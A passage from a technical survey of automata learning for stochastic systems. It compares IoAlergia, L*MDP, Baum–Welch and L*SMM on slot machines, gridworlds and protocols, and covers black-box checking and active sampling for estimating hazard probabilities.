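The times cover building the tree and one average run of the algorithm. The complete search for the best ε takes up to about three minutes for the first row and an hour for the last.

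The machine makes this task easy because every state has a different output. With four spins, there are 431 possible combinations of reels and spin count, five prizes and a final stop state, for a total of 437 states. A learner that merged all nodes with the same output, without any statistical test, would have found the same states. The missing state in the first row must be one whose output never appeared in the data. Some outputs are very rare. For example, a random player sees cherry, grape and bar after exactly three spins in about one game in 4,500.

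A model with the right number of states can still have imprecise probabilities. The 72,250 sequences contain about a million steps, which is about 40 on average for each of the largest machine's 24,121 transitions. Still, the maximum and minimum probabilities of winning each prize and the maximum expected winnings approached their true values as the datasets grew.

Mao and colleagues also checked which spin the learned model recommended in the 125 configurations that can follow one spin of each reel. With three apples showing and one spin left, for example, the best choice is reel 3, because only that reel can produce a prize (2 coins for a bar, 1 for a cherry). They scored these recommendations by weighting each configuration by the maximum probability of reaching it. Even with the smallest datasets, the learned models scored above the 25% expected from random choices. With the largest,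 their recommendations were almost the same as the true model's.

### Two bars that look the same

In a second version of the machine, reel 2 has two kinds of bar that look identical. When the first kind is showing, reel 1 produces a bar with probability 0.30 and reel 3 with probability 0.05. With the second kind, these probabilities are swapped. Three bars now pay 20 coins.

The true models have between 510 and 2,016 states. IoAlergia again found 437, 867 and 1,297 states for the three smaller machines and at most 1,725 for the largest, so it did not detect the hidden difference. With enough data, the overall prize probabilities and the maximum expected winnings were good approximations. The recommended actions were noticeably worse, though still better than random in most cases.

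The model was much less accurate about what happens after a particular pair of bars. The table gives the probability that the next spin completes three bars. The third column gives this probability for a player who cannot tell the two kinds of bar apart, calculated from the machine's published probabilities.

| Reels after two spins | PRISM's maximum | Average over the hidden bars | Learned models |
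|---|---|---|---|
| bar, bar, not spun | 0.30 | 0.075 to 0.086 | 0.033 to 0.071 |
| not spun, bar, bar | 0.30 | 0.075 to 0.086 | 0.084 to 0.094 |
| bar, not spun, bar | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.055 to 0.093 |

Suppose that reel 1 shows a bar and the player then spins reel 2. The first kind of bar appears with probability 0.18 and the second with probability 0.02, so a bar on reel 2 is the first kind nine times in ten. The chance of a third bar on reel 3 is then 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.30 = 0.075. Because each trace leads to a single state in a deterministic MDP, the model can contain only this weighted average, not the separate probabilities 0.05 and 0.30.

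If the player spins reel 2 before reel 1, the average is 0.086. A deterministic model could represent the two orders as separate states, but at ε = 0.05 the Hoeffding test would need about 64,000 observations of each to distinguish 0.075 from 0.086.

The true value of 0.30 applies only when the second kind of bar is showing, and a player cannot tell when it is. The average of about 0.08 better predicts what a real player will achieve, so the learned models are less wrong than the comparison with 0.30 suggests. But the learned model cannot represent the 30% chance of three bars when the second kind is showing, which would matter if three bars stood for an accident.

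Averaging does not explain every error. In the last row, reel 2 has not yet spun, so there is no hidden bar, but the learned probabilities are still too high. Small samples may be part of the reason. A random player reaches this configuration in about one game in 200 and then spins reel 2 a third of the time, which gives fewer than 80 observations in 46,000 games.

A model can give accurate overall probabilities and still have large errors in rare configurations. The probability that the first two spins produce bars on reels 1 and 2 is at most 0.035, even for a player who aims for them, so an error of 0.27 in the next spin changes the overall probability by less than 0.01. A developer may never notice this error when using the model to assess risk before a run, but might when using it to monitor an agent during the run.

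The state-merging framework that von Berg and Aichernig added to AALpy in 2025 has the same limitation as the 2012 software.

### Outputs that hide the spin count

In 2016, Mao and colleagues tested IoAlergia on another slot machine, which Tappler and colleagues later adapted for their comparison with L\*MDP. Its reels start blank and then show either bars or apples, and bars become less likely with each round. The player can press a stop button, which ends the game with probability 0.5 and otherwise grants two extra rounds. The machine has 103 states when the game starts with three rounds and 161 when it starts with five.

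The slot machine is a deterministic MDP, so IoAlergia can learn it in principle. But its output shows the reels and not the spin count, and there are only 31 different outputs. The learner has to tell apart states with the same reels but different spin counts by how soon the game ends or by the chance of a bar on the next spin, which falls by only 0.14 per round on the five-round machine.

Mao and colleagues checked 61 properties. They measured the error of a learned probability p̄ against the true probability p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

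KL(p, p̄) = p · ln(p/p̄) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p̄)).

The error is infinite if the model calls an event impossible or certain when it is neither. With 20,000 symbols of data, this happened for four properties of the smaller machine and eight of the larger one. With 40,000 symbols or more, it no longer happened. (Inputs and outputs both count as symbols.)

For the smaller machine and a million symbols, the results depended on ε and on whether the algorithm pooled the counts of merged nodes before later tests:

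| ε | Counts used in the tests | States (true number 103) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | original tree | 133 | 0.0048 |
| 0.5 | pooled | 706 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | original tree | 80 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | pooled | 161 | 0.0056 |

When the true probability is 0.5, an error of 0.0048 corresponds to a difference of about 0.05, and an error of 0.013 to about 0.08. The model with too few states was the least accurate. Such a model usually can't behave exactly like the true one, whereas a model with extra states can, because some of its states can be duplicates. For most properties, the best values of ε were between 0.5 and 1.5, which gave models between one and ten times the true size.

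Rare events are harder to judge by this measure. Mao and colleagues singled out six properties with low true probabilities, between about 0.002 and 0.1 across the two machines, and reported errors of 0.001 to 0.01 for them. If the true probability is 0.0023, an error of 0.001 on this measure means that the model gives either about 0.0008 or about 0.0052, so the estimate of a rare accident could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Some events that were impossible in the smaller machine had probabilities of 0.001 to 0.01 in the learned models.

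The largest errors concerned the length of the game. On the five-round machine, a player who never presses stop reaches the end at step 7. Each successful stop adds two steps, so the maximum probability of avoiding the end for eight steps is 0.5. The models learned from 40,000 and 320,000 symbols gave a probability above 0.9. If the end of the game were an accident, a developer using these models would think an agent could almost certainly avoid it for eight steps, although even the best agent fails half the time.

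False merges are a likely cause. If the learner merges a state with one round left and a state with four rounds left, the player in the model can sometimes regain lost rounds just by spinning. The scheduler that maximises the length of the game will use these false loops. The same models also gave a probability of only 0.95 to 0.99 that a player could avoid the end for six steps, although this probability is 1 in the real machine.

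The learned probabilities eventually converged for all 61 properties, but the amount of data required varied greatly, and neither the number of states nor the complexity of the formula predicted it. Running time was less of a problem because it grew only linearly with the data, although the worst case is cubic in the size of the tree.

### A cluster of workstations

The same study applied a continuous-time version of the algorithm to a computer network with two groups of workstations. Each group has a switch, and a backbone connects the two switches. Workstations run for two hours on average before they fail, switches for five and the backbone for ten. The algorithm receives the sequence of outputs and the time between them. There are no inputs, so each property has a single probability instead of a maximum and a minimum.

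With about 400 sequences, the results were:

| Workstations per group | True states | Learned states | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 213 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 648 | 578 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 968 | 794 | 0.053 |

The errors are averages over more than 600 random formulas for each network, with time limits of up to 20 hours. A crude model with one state per output and equal transition probabilities had errors between 0.29 and 0.42. Learning took 9 to 16 seconds on a laptop. The model for eight workstations was accurate on average even though it was missing 70 states, probably because the network rarely visited them. The error could still be large for a formula about those states.

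### Baum–Welch learning, which allows hidden states

The Baum–Welch algorithm is a standard method for learning hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved Markov chain produces the outputs. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to MDPs. Unlike IoAlergia, the adapted algorithm can learn models in which the same trace can lead to different states, but the user must choose the number of states in advance.

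The algorithm starts with a guess, often a random one, for all the probabilities. For each trace, it then calculates how likely the environment was to be in each state at each step. Let F(q, t) be the probability, given the inputs, that the current model produces the outputs up to step t and is then in state q. Let B(q, t) be the probability that it produces the remaining outputs from there. Then

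P(q at step t | trace) = F(q, t) · B(q, t) / Σ over states r of F(r, t) · B(r, t).

The algorithm uses these probabilities as fractional counts. If it believes that the hidden bar is the first kind with probability 0.9, the next spin counts as 0.9 of an observation in one state and 0.1 in the other. It then updates the model:

new probability of output o and next state q′ after input i in q = (expected number of such transitions) / (expected number of uses of i in q).

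Each round leaves the likelihood of the data the same or raises it, and the algorithm stops when the improvement becomes very small.

In one experiment, Bacci and colleagues compared the method with Alergia on a Markov chain that generates letter sequences, using 10,000 training sequences of length 5. For each number of states, they tuned Alergia to produce a model of that size. The table gives the divergence from the true distribution, so lower numbers are better.

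| States | Alergia | Baum–Welch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.256 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.376 | 0.095 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 13 | 0.002 | 0.155 |
| 15 | 0.001 | 0.161 |

Baum–Welch was much better for small models, but Alergia matched it at 12 states and was better from 13 onwards. Bacci and colleagues suggest that Baum–Welch may overfit when it has too many states, or may leave some of them almost unchanged from the initial guess. There is some doubt about the exact figures, because models with a divergence of 0.001 had an average log-likelihood of about −2.81 per test sequence, which should be close to the best possible, yet the seven-state Baum–Welch model scored a higher −2.66.

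The second experiment used a small grid world, in which a robot moves in four directions and sometimes slips. The learners received 1,000 traces of length 10.

| Model | States | Log-likelihood per training trace | Log-likelihood per test trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | | −4.17 | −4.26 |
| Baum–Welch | 9 | −4.90 | −4.99 |
| IoAlergia | 10 | −13.83 | some traces impossible |

In geometric mean, Baum–Welch assigned each training trace about half its true probability, while IoAlergia assigned about 1/16,000 of it. IoAlergia was orders of magnitude faster in all the experiments. Both systems had deterministic models, so the comparison shows an advantage for Baum–Welch on small datasets but does not test how much hidden states help.

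Bacci and colleagues also developed an active version that favours inputs it has rarely tried in the states it is probably in. On a larger grid world with 35 states, it learned a 19-state model from 1,200 traces. For one property, the maximum probability of reaching the goal within 16 steps while avoiding a certain terrain, the true value is 0.691. The Baum–Welch model gave 0.806, while a 21-state IoAlergia model learned from 387,746 traces gave 0.180.

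Baum–Welch can't add a transition that has zero probability in the current model. Such a transition has an expected count of zero, so its probability stays zero in the next round, even if the new data contain it. Further training may therefore never add a hazard that is missing from a deterministic starting model. L\*MDP handles this case better because it treats an output that is impossible under its current model as a counterexample.

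Hidden states also create a problem that more data cannot solve, because different hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same distribution of outputs. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) explains this and proves that an algorithm can use polynomial memory to decide whether a given model is unique. It also proves that this decision problem is coNP-hard for some simple families of models, so a fast general method is unlikely.

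If there are no inputs, this ambiguity does not affect the probabilities of observable events. With inputs, it can change Pmax. Suppose an environment enters hidden state X or Y with equal probability, and input a succeeds only in X and input b only in Y. An agent that cannot see the state succeeds half the time, so traces with one attempt per run cannot distinguish this environment from a simpler one where both inputs always succeed with probability 0.5. But a standard model checker lets the scheduler see the state, so Pmax is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Anyone who checks a Baum–Welch model therefore needs a method that restricts the scheduler to what the agent can observe.

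The software is now easier to use. *Jajapy* (Reynouard, Ingólfsdóttir and Bacci) presents a Python library that learns Markov chains and MDPs from partly observable runs and can also estimate the unknown probabilities in a model the user has already written. Reynouard designed the library to work with the model checkers PRISM and Storm (*On learning stochastic models*, 2023).

When developers control what the system records, improving the outputs may help more than changing the algorithm. IoAlergia worked best when the outputs nearly identified the state, as they did on the slot machine that displayed its spin count. Adding a step counter or a fault code to the log can make a difficult learning problem easy.

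## Experiments comparing the two learners on equal amounts of data

In 2019, Tappler and colleagues compared L\*MDP with IoAlergia on two gridworlds, a consensus protocol and a slot machine. L\*MDP chose its own tests until its stopping rule ended the run. IoAlergia then received traces with about the same total number of outputs, generated from uniformly random inputs and averaging eight outputs each. PRISM calculated maximum probabilities for the same properties in the true model and both learned models.

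The tables show the 2019 results, which come from one run per system. In cells with two numbers, the one for L\*MDP comes first. The distance is the bisimilarity distance to the true model, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| System | True states | Learned states | Traces | Seconds | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | 35 | 35 / 21 | 391,530 / 387,746 | 118 / 21 | 0.14 / 0.52 |
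| Second gridworld | 72 | 72 / 31 | 515,950 / 457,927 | 167 / 15 | 0.11 / 0.58 |
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 163 / 94 | 98,064 / 67,208 | 3,189 / 3.5 | 0.11 / 0.45 |
| Slot machine | 109 | 109 / 97 | 7,542,332 / 3,036,332 | 18,048 / 519 | 0.05 / 0.25 |

| System | Event | True Pmax | L\*MDP | IoAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | F≤11 goal | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.231 |
| First gridworld | (not grass) U≤14 goal | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.158 |
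| First gridworld | (not sand) U≤16 goal | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.180 |
| Second gridworld | F≤14 goal | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.021 |
| Second gridworld | (not sand) U≤20 goal | 0.142 | 0.164 | 0.024 |
| Consensus protocol | The processes disagree | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| Consensus protocol | They disagree in under 40 steps | 0.0017 | 0 | 0 |
| Consensus protocol | Both choose tails | 0.556 | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| Consensus protocol | Both choose tails in under 40 steps | 0.267 | 0.307 | 0.269 |
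| Slot machine | The player wins the top prize | 0.364 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Slot machine | The game has not ended after nine steps | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.400 |

The journal version of 2021 repeated every experiment ten times and reached the same overall verdict.

### Gridworlds in which many places look alike

In the gridworlds, a robot moves in four directions over concrete, grass, sand and mud. The output shows only the terrain under the robot, whether it has bumped into a wall and whether it has reached the goal, and the learner has to work out a map from this output. A move onto concrete always succeeds, but some other moves can put the robot on the wrong tile. An attempt to enter mud, for example, ends on a neighbouring tile with probability 0.4.

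In Tappler and colleagues' experiments, L\*MDP found the correct number of states in both gridworlds, and did so again in all ten repetitions of each. IoAlergia's models had about half the correct number of states and made the goal look much harder to reach than it was. If the goal in the larger gridworld were an accident, IoAlergia's model would put the maximum probability of the accident within 14 steps at 2%, when the true figure is 93%. Chance does not explain the gap between the learners, because in the ten repetitions on the smaller gridworld, Pmax(F≤11 goal) averaged 0.960 for L\*MDP and 0.211 for IoAlergia, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.049.

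Random traces spread thinly over the prefix tree. With four inputs to choose from, only about two of the 387,746 traces would contain a particular seven-step history followed by a particular input, even if every output along the way were certain. At IoAlergia's setting, the compatibility test needs at least four observations at a node to distinguish a certain output from an impossible one, however much data the other node has. From about seven steps onwards, the test therefore separates almost no nodes with the same label. In the larger gridworld, the goal is in the corner opposite the robot's start, about a dozen moves away.

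L\*MDP's results also contain an error that repeating the experiment does not remove. For (not sand) U≤20 goal, the ten runs on the larger gridworld averaged 0.154 with a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the true value is 0.142. One possible reason is that Pmax is a maximum over estimates, so the best scheduler in the learned model favours inputs whose chance of success happens to be overestimated. Estimates of Pmax would then be slightly too pessimistic for a hazard and slightly too optimistic for a goal.

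### Small differences on the slot machine

The slot machine is a variant of the one Mao and colleagues used to test IoAlergia in 2016, so the learner again has to detect small differences in probability.

Tappler and colleagues ran L\*MDP on it with two stopping thresholds for the share of unambiguous traces:

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 4.8 million | 24.3 million |
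| States, L\*MDP | 109 | 109 |
| Distance, L\*MDP | 0.163 | 0.049 |
| Game not over after nine steps, L\*MDP (true value 0.25) | 0.301 | 0.261 |
| States, IoAlergia | 86 | 97 |
| Distance, IoAlergia | 0.298 | 0.252 |
| Game not over after nine steps, IoAlergia (true value 0.25) | 0.328 | 0.400 |

With the smaller dataset, L\*MDP learned a model with the right number of states but probably some wrong transitions. A correct state count is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate, and a developer can use it only if they know the true count. For IoAlergia, five times as much data reduced the distance only slightly and made the estimate for a long game worse. Mao and colleagues had seen their largest errors on the same kind of property.

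A single run can be misleading. In the single run from 2019, IoAlergia estimated the probability of one rare result (three apples after three spins, followed by no prize) at half its true value of 0.026. In the journal version, its average estimate over ten runs was almost exactly right. The amount of data L\*MDP used was less predictable. With the stricter threshold, four of its ten runs reached the limit of 18,000 rounds without satisfying the stopping rule.

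### A failure that neither learner found

The consensus protocol, which James Aspnes and Maurice Herlihy published in 1990, helps several processes agree on a random value. Each process repeatedly flips a coin and moves a shared counter up for heads or down for tails. A process chooses heads if it reads a value near the upper end and tails if it reads one near the lower end. Tappler and colleagues used two processes, and each input lets one of them take a step.

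The protocol fails if the first process chooses heads and the second chooses tails. For this to happen, the first process must decide while the counter is near the top, and the counter must then move to the bottom before the second process decides. Under the worst possible scheduling, this happens with probability 0.107. The probability was 0 in both learned models, and in the journal version it was 0 in all ten repetitions.

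Both learners treated the failure as impossible because it never occurred in their data. The traces were far too short. Finishing the protocol takes at least 14 steps, even without a failure, but the traces in the 2019 experiment averaged 5.5 outputs for L\*MDP and 8 for IoAlergia. Only about one in 200 of IoAlergia's traces lasted 40 steps or more. In fewer than 40 steps, even the worst scheduler causes a disagreement with probability only 0.0017, so most of the 0.107 comes from longer runs.

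Collecting more traces of the same kind would not have helped much. IoAlergia received about a million random traces across the ten repetitions, and none contained a disagreement. By the 3/n rule, at most about three in a million random traces of this length would contain one, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to randomly chosen inputs. Another agent could cause disagreements much more often, and the worst scheduler does so in about one run in nine.

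L\*MDP's safeguards did not reveal the problem either. Tappler and colleagues report that the stopping rule detected convergence after relatively few traces on this protocol. The average model had only about 164 of the 272 states, but chaos was unreachable, so the computed probability of reaching either the failure or chaos would also have been 0. At the edge of the explored region, such a model must either treat an unobserved output as impossible or return to a known state where the real protocol moves to a new one.

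A Pmax of 0 from a learned model therefore means only that the model contains no path to the event. Before relying on it, a developer should check whether the event's label occurs in the traces and whether enough traces are as long as the period of interest. If L\*MDP's stopping probability were 0.02 instead of 0.25, nearly half of its equivalence tests would last at least 40 steps, unless a counterexample ended them sooner. They would still mostly target states already in the hypothesis, whereas black-box checking directs its tests at the event itself.

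Both learners tended to overestimate the values of the protocol's other properties. Over all eight properties, the average error was 0.066 for L\*MDP and 0.138 for IoAlergia. IoAlergia was more accurate on two of them, including the probability that both processes choose tails in under 40 steps.

### Traces, thresholds and tuning

L\*MDP and IoAlergia learned from different traces, so the better model could be due to better data. But when Tappler and colleagues gave IoAlergia the traces from L\*MDP, its accuracy fell, especially in bisimilarity distance. The 2019 version reports this as the overall result, while the journal version reports it only in many cases. Both versions give figures only for the random traces, so the size of the effect is unknown.

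This result makes it unlikely that L\*MDP's traces are better for every learner. They may still be better for L\*MDP, which chooses them to fill the gaps in its own table. The reverse experiment, in which L\*MDP learns from random inputs only, would show how much this matters, because any remaining advantage would come from how it groups the data. Tappler and colleagues expect that fixing the inputs would reduce efficiency and accuracy, but they do not report such an experiment.

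The two learners also used different significance levels. IoAlergia's ε of 10,000/N, where N is the total length of the traces, was always below L\*MDP's fixed 0.05, so IoAlergia needed a larger difference to keep two nodes apart:

| System | IoAlergia's ε | Extra width of its threshold | Extra observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | 0.0032 | 32% | 74% |
| Second gridworld | 0.0027 | 34% | 79% |
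| Consensus protocol | 0.019 | 13% | 27% |
| Slot machine | 0.0004 | 52% | 130% |

In the gridworlds, this can explain only a small part of the gap. Each further step into the tree cuts the data at a node to less than a quarter, so reducing the required observations by a factor of 1.74 would let the test work less than half a step deeper. The effect could be larger on the slot machine, where the states' probabilities differ only slightly and the number of observations decides whether the test can detect the differences. At ε = 0.5, within the range that worked best for Mao and colleagues on their version of the machine, the threshold would have been 60% narrower than the one used here. IoAlergia might therefore have done considerably better on the slot machine after a search for the best ε.

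L\*MDP also separates two rows when an output has appeared in only one of them. IoAlergia cannot reproduce this rule with any choice of ε. The rule suits the gridworlds, where tiles that look the same often differ in whether a wall or a patch of mud is next to them.

Tappler and colleagues wrote both implementations and chose all the settings, including the fixed α that suited L\*MDP. They took IoAlergia's formula for ε from Mao and colleagues, who had used it in one of two configurations, and found that it performed well. Kim Larsen is an author of both the L\*MDP paper and the original IoAlergia work, which makes a careless implementation of IoAlergia less likely but does not make the comparison independent. Bacci and colleagues also found IoAlergia inaccurate on a small gridworld, but Larsen and Giovanni Bacci worked on both that paper and L\*MDP.

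"Equal amounts of data" here means equal numbers of outputs. On the slot machine, L\*MDP used 2.5 times as many traces as IoAlergia, because its traces were shorter. If resetting the environment takes a lot of time or resources, this definition favours L\*MDP.

### The price of a trace

All the running times in the first table come from simulations, in which a trace takes almost no time to generate. Under these conditions L\*MDP looks slow, taking five hours on the slot machine compared with 8.7 minutes for IoAlergia. In the journal version, L\*MDP averaged 2.5 hours and IoAlergia 17.9 minutes. L\*MDP was faster than before despite using more data, perhaps because the newer version also removes columns it no longer needs.

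A real environment takes time to respond. Tappler and colleagues consider a case in which one trace takes 20 milliseconds. Applying this figure to all four systems gives the following times:

| System | L\*MDP, computing | L\*MDP, sampling | IoAlergia, computing | IoAlergia, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | 2 min | 2.2 h | 21 s | 2.2 h |
| Second gridworld | 3 min | 2.9 h | 15 s | 2.5 h |
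| Consensus protocol | 53 min | 33 min | 4 s | 22 min |
| Slot machine | 5 h | 42 h | 8.7 min | 17 h |

In the gridworlds, the two learners now take about the same total time, and L\*MDP is more accurate. On the slot machine, L\*MDP takes 47 hours in total and IoAlergia takes 17, mostly because of the difference in the number of traces.

The consensus protocol is an exception, because L\*MDP still spends more time computing than sampling. Before each search for counterexamples, it calculates a scheduler for reaching every state of the hypothesis, which takes longer as the number of states grows. On this protocol, sampling takes longer than computing only when each trace takes more than about 33 milliseconds. An agent that operates a web browser or a robot usually takes much longer. At one second per trace, the first gridworld alone would take four and a half days.

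Much of this need for data comes from randomness. In a deterministic system, one test shows what follows a given input, while a stochastic learner has to repeat the test until it can estimate a distribution. Automata learning can need little data when the system is deterministic. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) used L\* and a passive learner to recover controllers from a standard benchmark collection. Neural state-space models trained by gradient descent on the same task needed orders of magnitude more data and failed to learn the state structure. Even so, Fishell et al. regard querying as the main bottleneck of active learning.

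### Putting outputs on the transitions

The number of traces also depends on the kind of model. Outputs belong to states in an MDP but to transitions in a stochastic Mealy machine, where δ(q, i) is therefore a probability distribution over pairs of a next state and an output. The original coffee machine needs three MDP states but only two Mealy states, because it behaves the same way after serving coffee as at init.

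The gridworlds also have fewer states as Mealy machines, 19 and 42 instead of 35 and 72. When a robot bumps into a wall, it stays on its tile, but the output changes to "wall". An MDP therefore needs an extra state for the same position, and the learner has to collect data for both states. A simple translation recovers the MDP for PRISM by creating one MDP state for each combination of a Mealy state and an output that can lead to it, then adding an initial state.

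*Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems (extended version)* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024) adapts L\*MDP to create L\*SMM, which learns stochastic Mealy machines. The paper also changes how the learner samples and when it stops, and these changes work for MDPs as well.

Each round now directs more tests towards traces whose state is uncertain. If a trace fits c different representatives, its weight is

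w = max(2(c − 1), 1).

A trace that fits three representatives has weight 4, and one that fits a single representative has weight 1. Inputs that lead to traces with higher weights are more likely to be chosen. The number of tests in a round is half the total weight, so the user no longer has to set it.

The new stopping rule ends learning when the share of unambiguous traces stops rising, whatever its level. In two of the examples, the errors were already close to zero when this share reached about 0.8. Waiting for 0.99, as the 2019 experiments did, would have used many more traces without improving the model.

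The new experiments ran in AALpy, with 20 repetitions per system. They added three protocols: MQTT, which connected devices use for messages, the internet protocol TCP, and Bluetooth Low Energy. Muškardin and colleagues took deterministic models of these protocols learned in earlier work and added random crashes. The table separates the effect of the improved algorithm from that of the Mealy format.

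| System | Traces, original L\*MDP | Traces, improved L\*MDP | Traces, L\*SMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | 391,530 | 68,736 | 44,954 |
| Second gridworld | 515,950 | 199,789 | 113,690 |
| MQTT | 300,500 | 68,964 | 39,904 |
| TCP | 279,423 | 98,333 | 54,514 |
| Bluetooth | 317,446 | 94,525 | 35,605 |
| Slot machine | 1,567,487 | 456,243 | 622,285 |

Most of the saving comes from better sampling and earlier stopping, which reduced the number of traces by a factor of 2.6 to 5.7. On five systems, the Mealy format reduced the number by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.7. It also cut computing time, for example from 41 to 30 seconds on the second gridworld and from 17 to 7 seconds on Bluetooth. At 20 milliseconds per trace, sampling the first gridworld would take 15 minutes instead of more than two hours.

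The slot machine was the exception, where L\*SMM needed 36% more traces and five times the computing time. Its Mealy machine is only slightly smaller than its MDP, and in the MDP the labels alone distinguish many of the states. Results also varied with the type of system when the systems were randomly generated. L\*SMM needed 53% to 96% fewer traces than the MDP learner on random Mealy machines, but usually needed more on random MDPs, in one case 73% more. Muškardin and colleagues expect the Mealy format to suit most real systems, but a developer can't know in advance whether it will suit a particular environment.

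The new experiments also include IoAlergia, which received as many random traces as the original L\*MDP used. The table gives the mean error over each system's properties.

| System | L\*SMM | Original L\*MDP | IoAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.667 |
| Second gridworld | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.163 |
| MQTT | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| TCP | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.190 |
| Bluetooth | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.100 |
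| Slot machine | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.350 |

IoAlergia had the largest error on every system, but the difference was negligible on MQTT. State merging can evidently be good enough for some environments when it has 300,000 random traces.

The sizes of the other gaps are uncertain because these averages differ from the earlier ones. Averaging the 2019 values for the same properties gives IoAlergia a mean error of 0.66 on the second gridworld and 0.03 on the slot machine, compared with 0.163 and 0.350 here. L\*MDP's error on the second gridworld was 0.009 in 2019 and is 0.069 here. New runs with different traces and settings may explain some of these differences. All of these comparisons predate the state-merging variants that von Berg and Aichernig added to AALpy in 2025.

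Muškardin and colleagues also tried replacing the Hoeffding test with Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares all the outputs in a cell at once. For example, if one cell has 147 coffees and 7 resets, and another has 65 coffees and 16 resets, then resets make up 5% of the first and 20% of the second. At α = 0.05, the Hoeffding test still treats the cells as compatible, while the chi-squared test separates them. On MQTT and Bluetooth, however, the more sensitive chi-squared test brought no clear benefit. Its results varied more from run to run, and the Hoeffding test tended to give slightly smaller errors.

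Long counterexamples also require more tests. If every step has two equally likely outputs, observing one particular trace of eight steps takes 256 tests on average. L\*SMM therefore sorts its equivalence tests by length and looks for a short counterexample first. A method by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire extracts the shortest informative ending from a counterexample. It is very efficient for deterministic systems, but on the slot machine it had to repeat specific traces many times, so it needed 1.08 million traces, compared with 564,000 for adding all the counterexample's prefixes to the table.

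### Too many visits to the initial state

Every L\*MDP test starts with a reset, so the learner repeatedly samples the same first few steps. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025) point out in *Automata Learning* that frequent resets lead L\*-style learners of probabilistic models to oversample the region near the initial state and sample other parts much less.

The first gridworld has 35 states and four inputs, which make 140 state-input pairs. L\*MDP's 3.1 million outputs give an average of about 20,000 observations per pair, enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01. The pairs are not covered evenly, because all 391,530 traces begin in the same state. That state's four inputs average about 98,000 observations each, before counting later visits.

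Dengler and colleagues study systems with deterministic outputs but random delays. Their method first learns the structure with an ordinary algorithm such as L\* and counts how often it has used each transition. It then plans an efficient route that uses every transition as often as the delay estimates require. Planning this route is a version of the rural postman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip that covers a given set of streets. A reset counts as an extra street back to the start. Across a wide range of benchmarks, the method outperformed the simpler approach of repeating every test from the initial state.

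A learner of MDPs could not follow a fixed route, because random outputs would soon divert it. It would need a scheduler that reacts to each output, much as L\*MDP's equivalence tests already do. In long runs without resets, the learner would also have to use its hypothesis to decide which state each observation belongs to, and a false merge in that hypothesis would cause it to assign new data to the wrong state. L\*MDP avoids this by recording each observation under the complete history since the last reset, which is also why it needs so many resets.

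## Experiments that test the learned strategy on the real system

In the comparisons so far, the researchers used PRISM to calculate Pmax in the learned model and compared it with the known true value. A developer with an unknown environment doesn't have this value. But the model checker also produces the scheduler that achieves Pmax in the model, and the developer can run this scheduler on the environment and count how often the event happens. If the model predicts coffee in 96% of runs and the machine delivers it in 60%, the model is wrong somewhere on the paths the scheduler takes, and the new traces help to correct it.

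*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) introduced this loop for systems without randomness. After each round of learning, a model checker searches the current hypothesis for an input sequence that violates the specification, and a tester tries it on the system. A single run is enough either to expose a real fault or to show that the system's outputs contradict the hypothesis, which gives the learner a counterexample.

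Most later applications ran the model checker only once, on the finished model. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) studied systems whose full model they could learn, and found that checking every hypothesis detected violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when the full model was learned first. Finding no violation is much weaker evidence than finding one, because someone still has to establish that the hypothesis matches the system, as Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*.

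When the environment involves chance, the tester must run the scheduler many times to estimate a probability. The scheduler chooses each input based on the current state, but the tester sees only outputs, so the tester runs the learned model alongside the environment to track the state. The model is deterministic, so each input and output moves it to exactly one next state, which the scheduler uses to choose the next input. On the coffee machine that can jam, the model would be in the jammed state after a second coin, although the output is still beep.

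### Sampling where the data are uncertain

*Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes for System Verification* (Chen and Nielsen, 2012) presents an early method for choosing inputs for IoAlergia, which did not yet target a particular event. The program keeps a count for each input and output at every node of the prefix tree. The counts start at 1, so all outputs of an untried input are treated as equally likely. The program calculates how much one more observation would reduce the estimate's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. With two possible outputs, the first use of an input reduces the entropy by about 0.057. After 100 evenly divided observations, one more reduces it by only about 0.00005 on average.

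The value of input i at node q also includes what the tester could learn later in the same trace:

G(q, i) = Σ over outputs o of P(o | q, i) · [Δ(q, i, o) + γ · max over inputs j of G(qio, j)].

Here Δ is the immediate reduction in entropy, and qio is the node that follows. The factor γ is below 1 because the trace may end before reaching the later steps. The tester always chooses the input with the highest value, which may be a familiar input that leads to an unfamiliar part of the tree.

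Chen and Nielsen tested active sampling on slot machines with up to 4, 6 or 8 spins, starting from 1,600 random sequences. On the smallest machine, 3,000 actively chosen sequences gave a model that predicted new runs about as well as one learned from 6,400 random sequences. The actively learned model's prize probabilities were also closer to the true ones. Active sampling needed less data on the two larger machines too.

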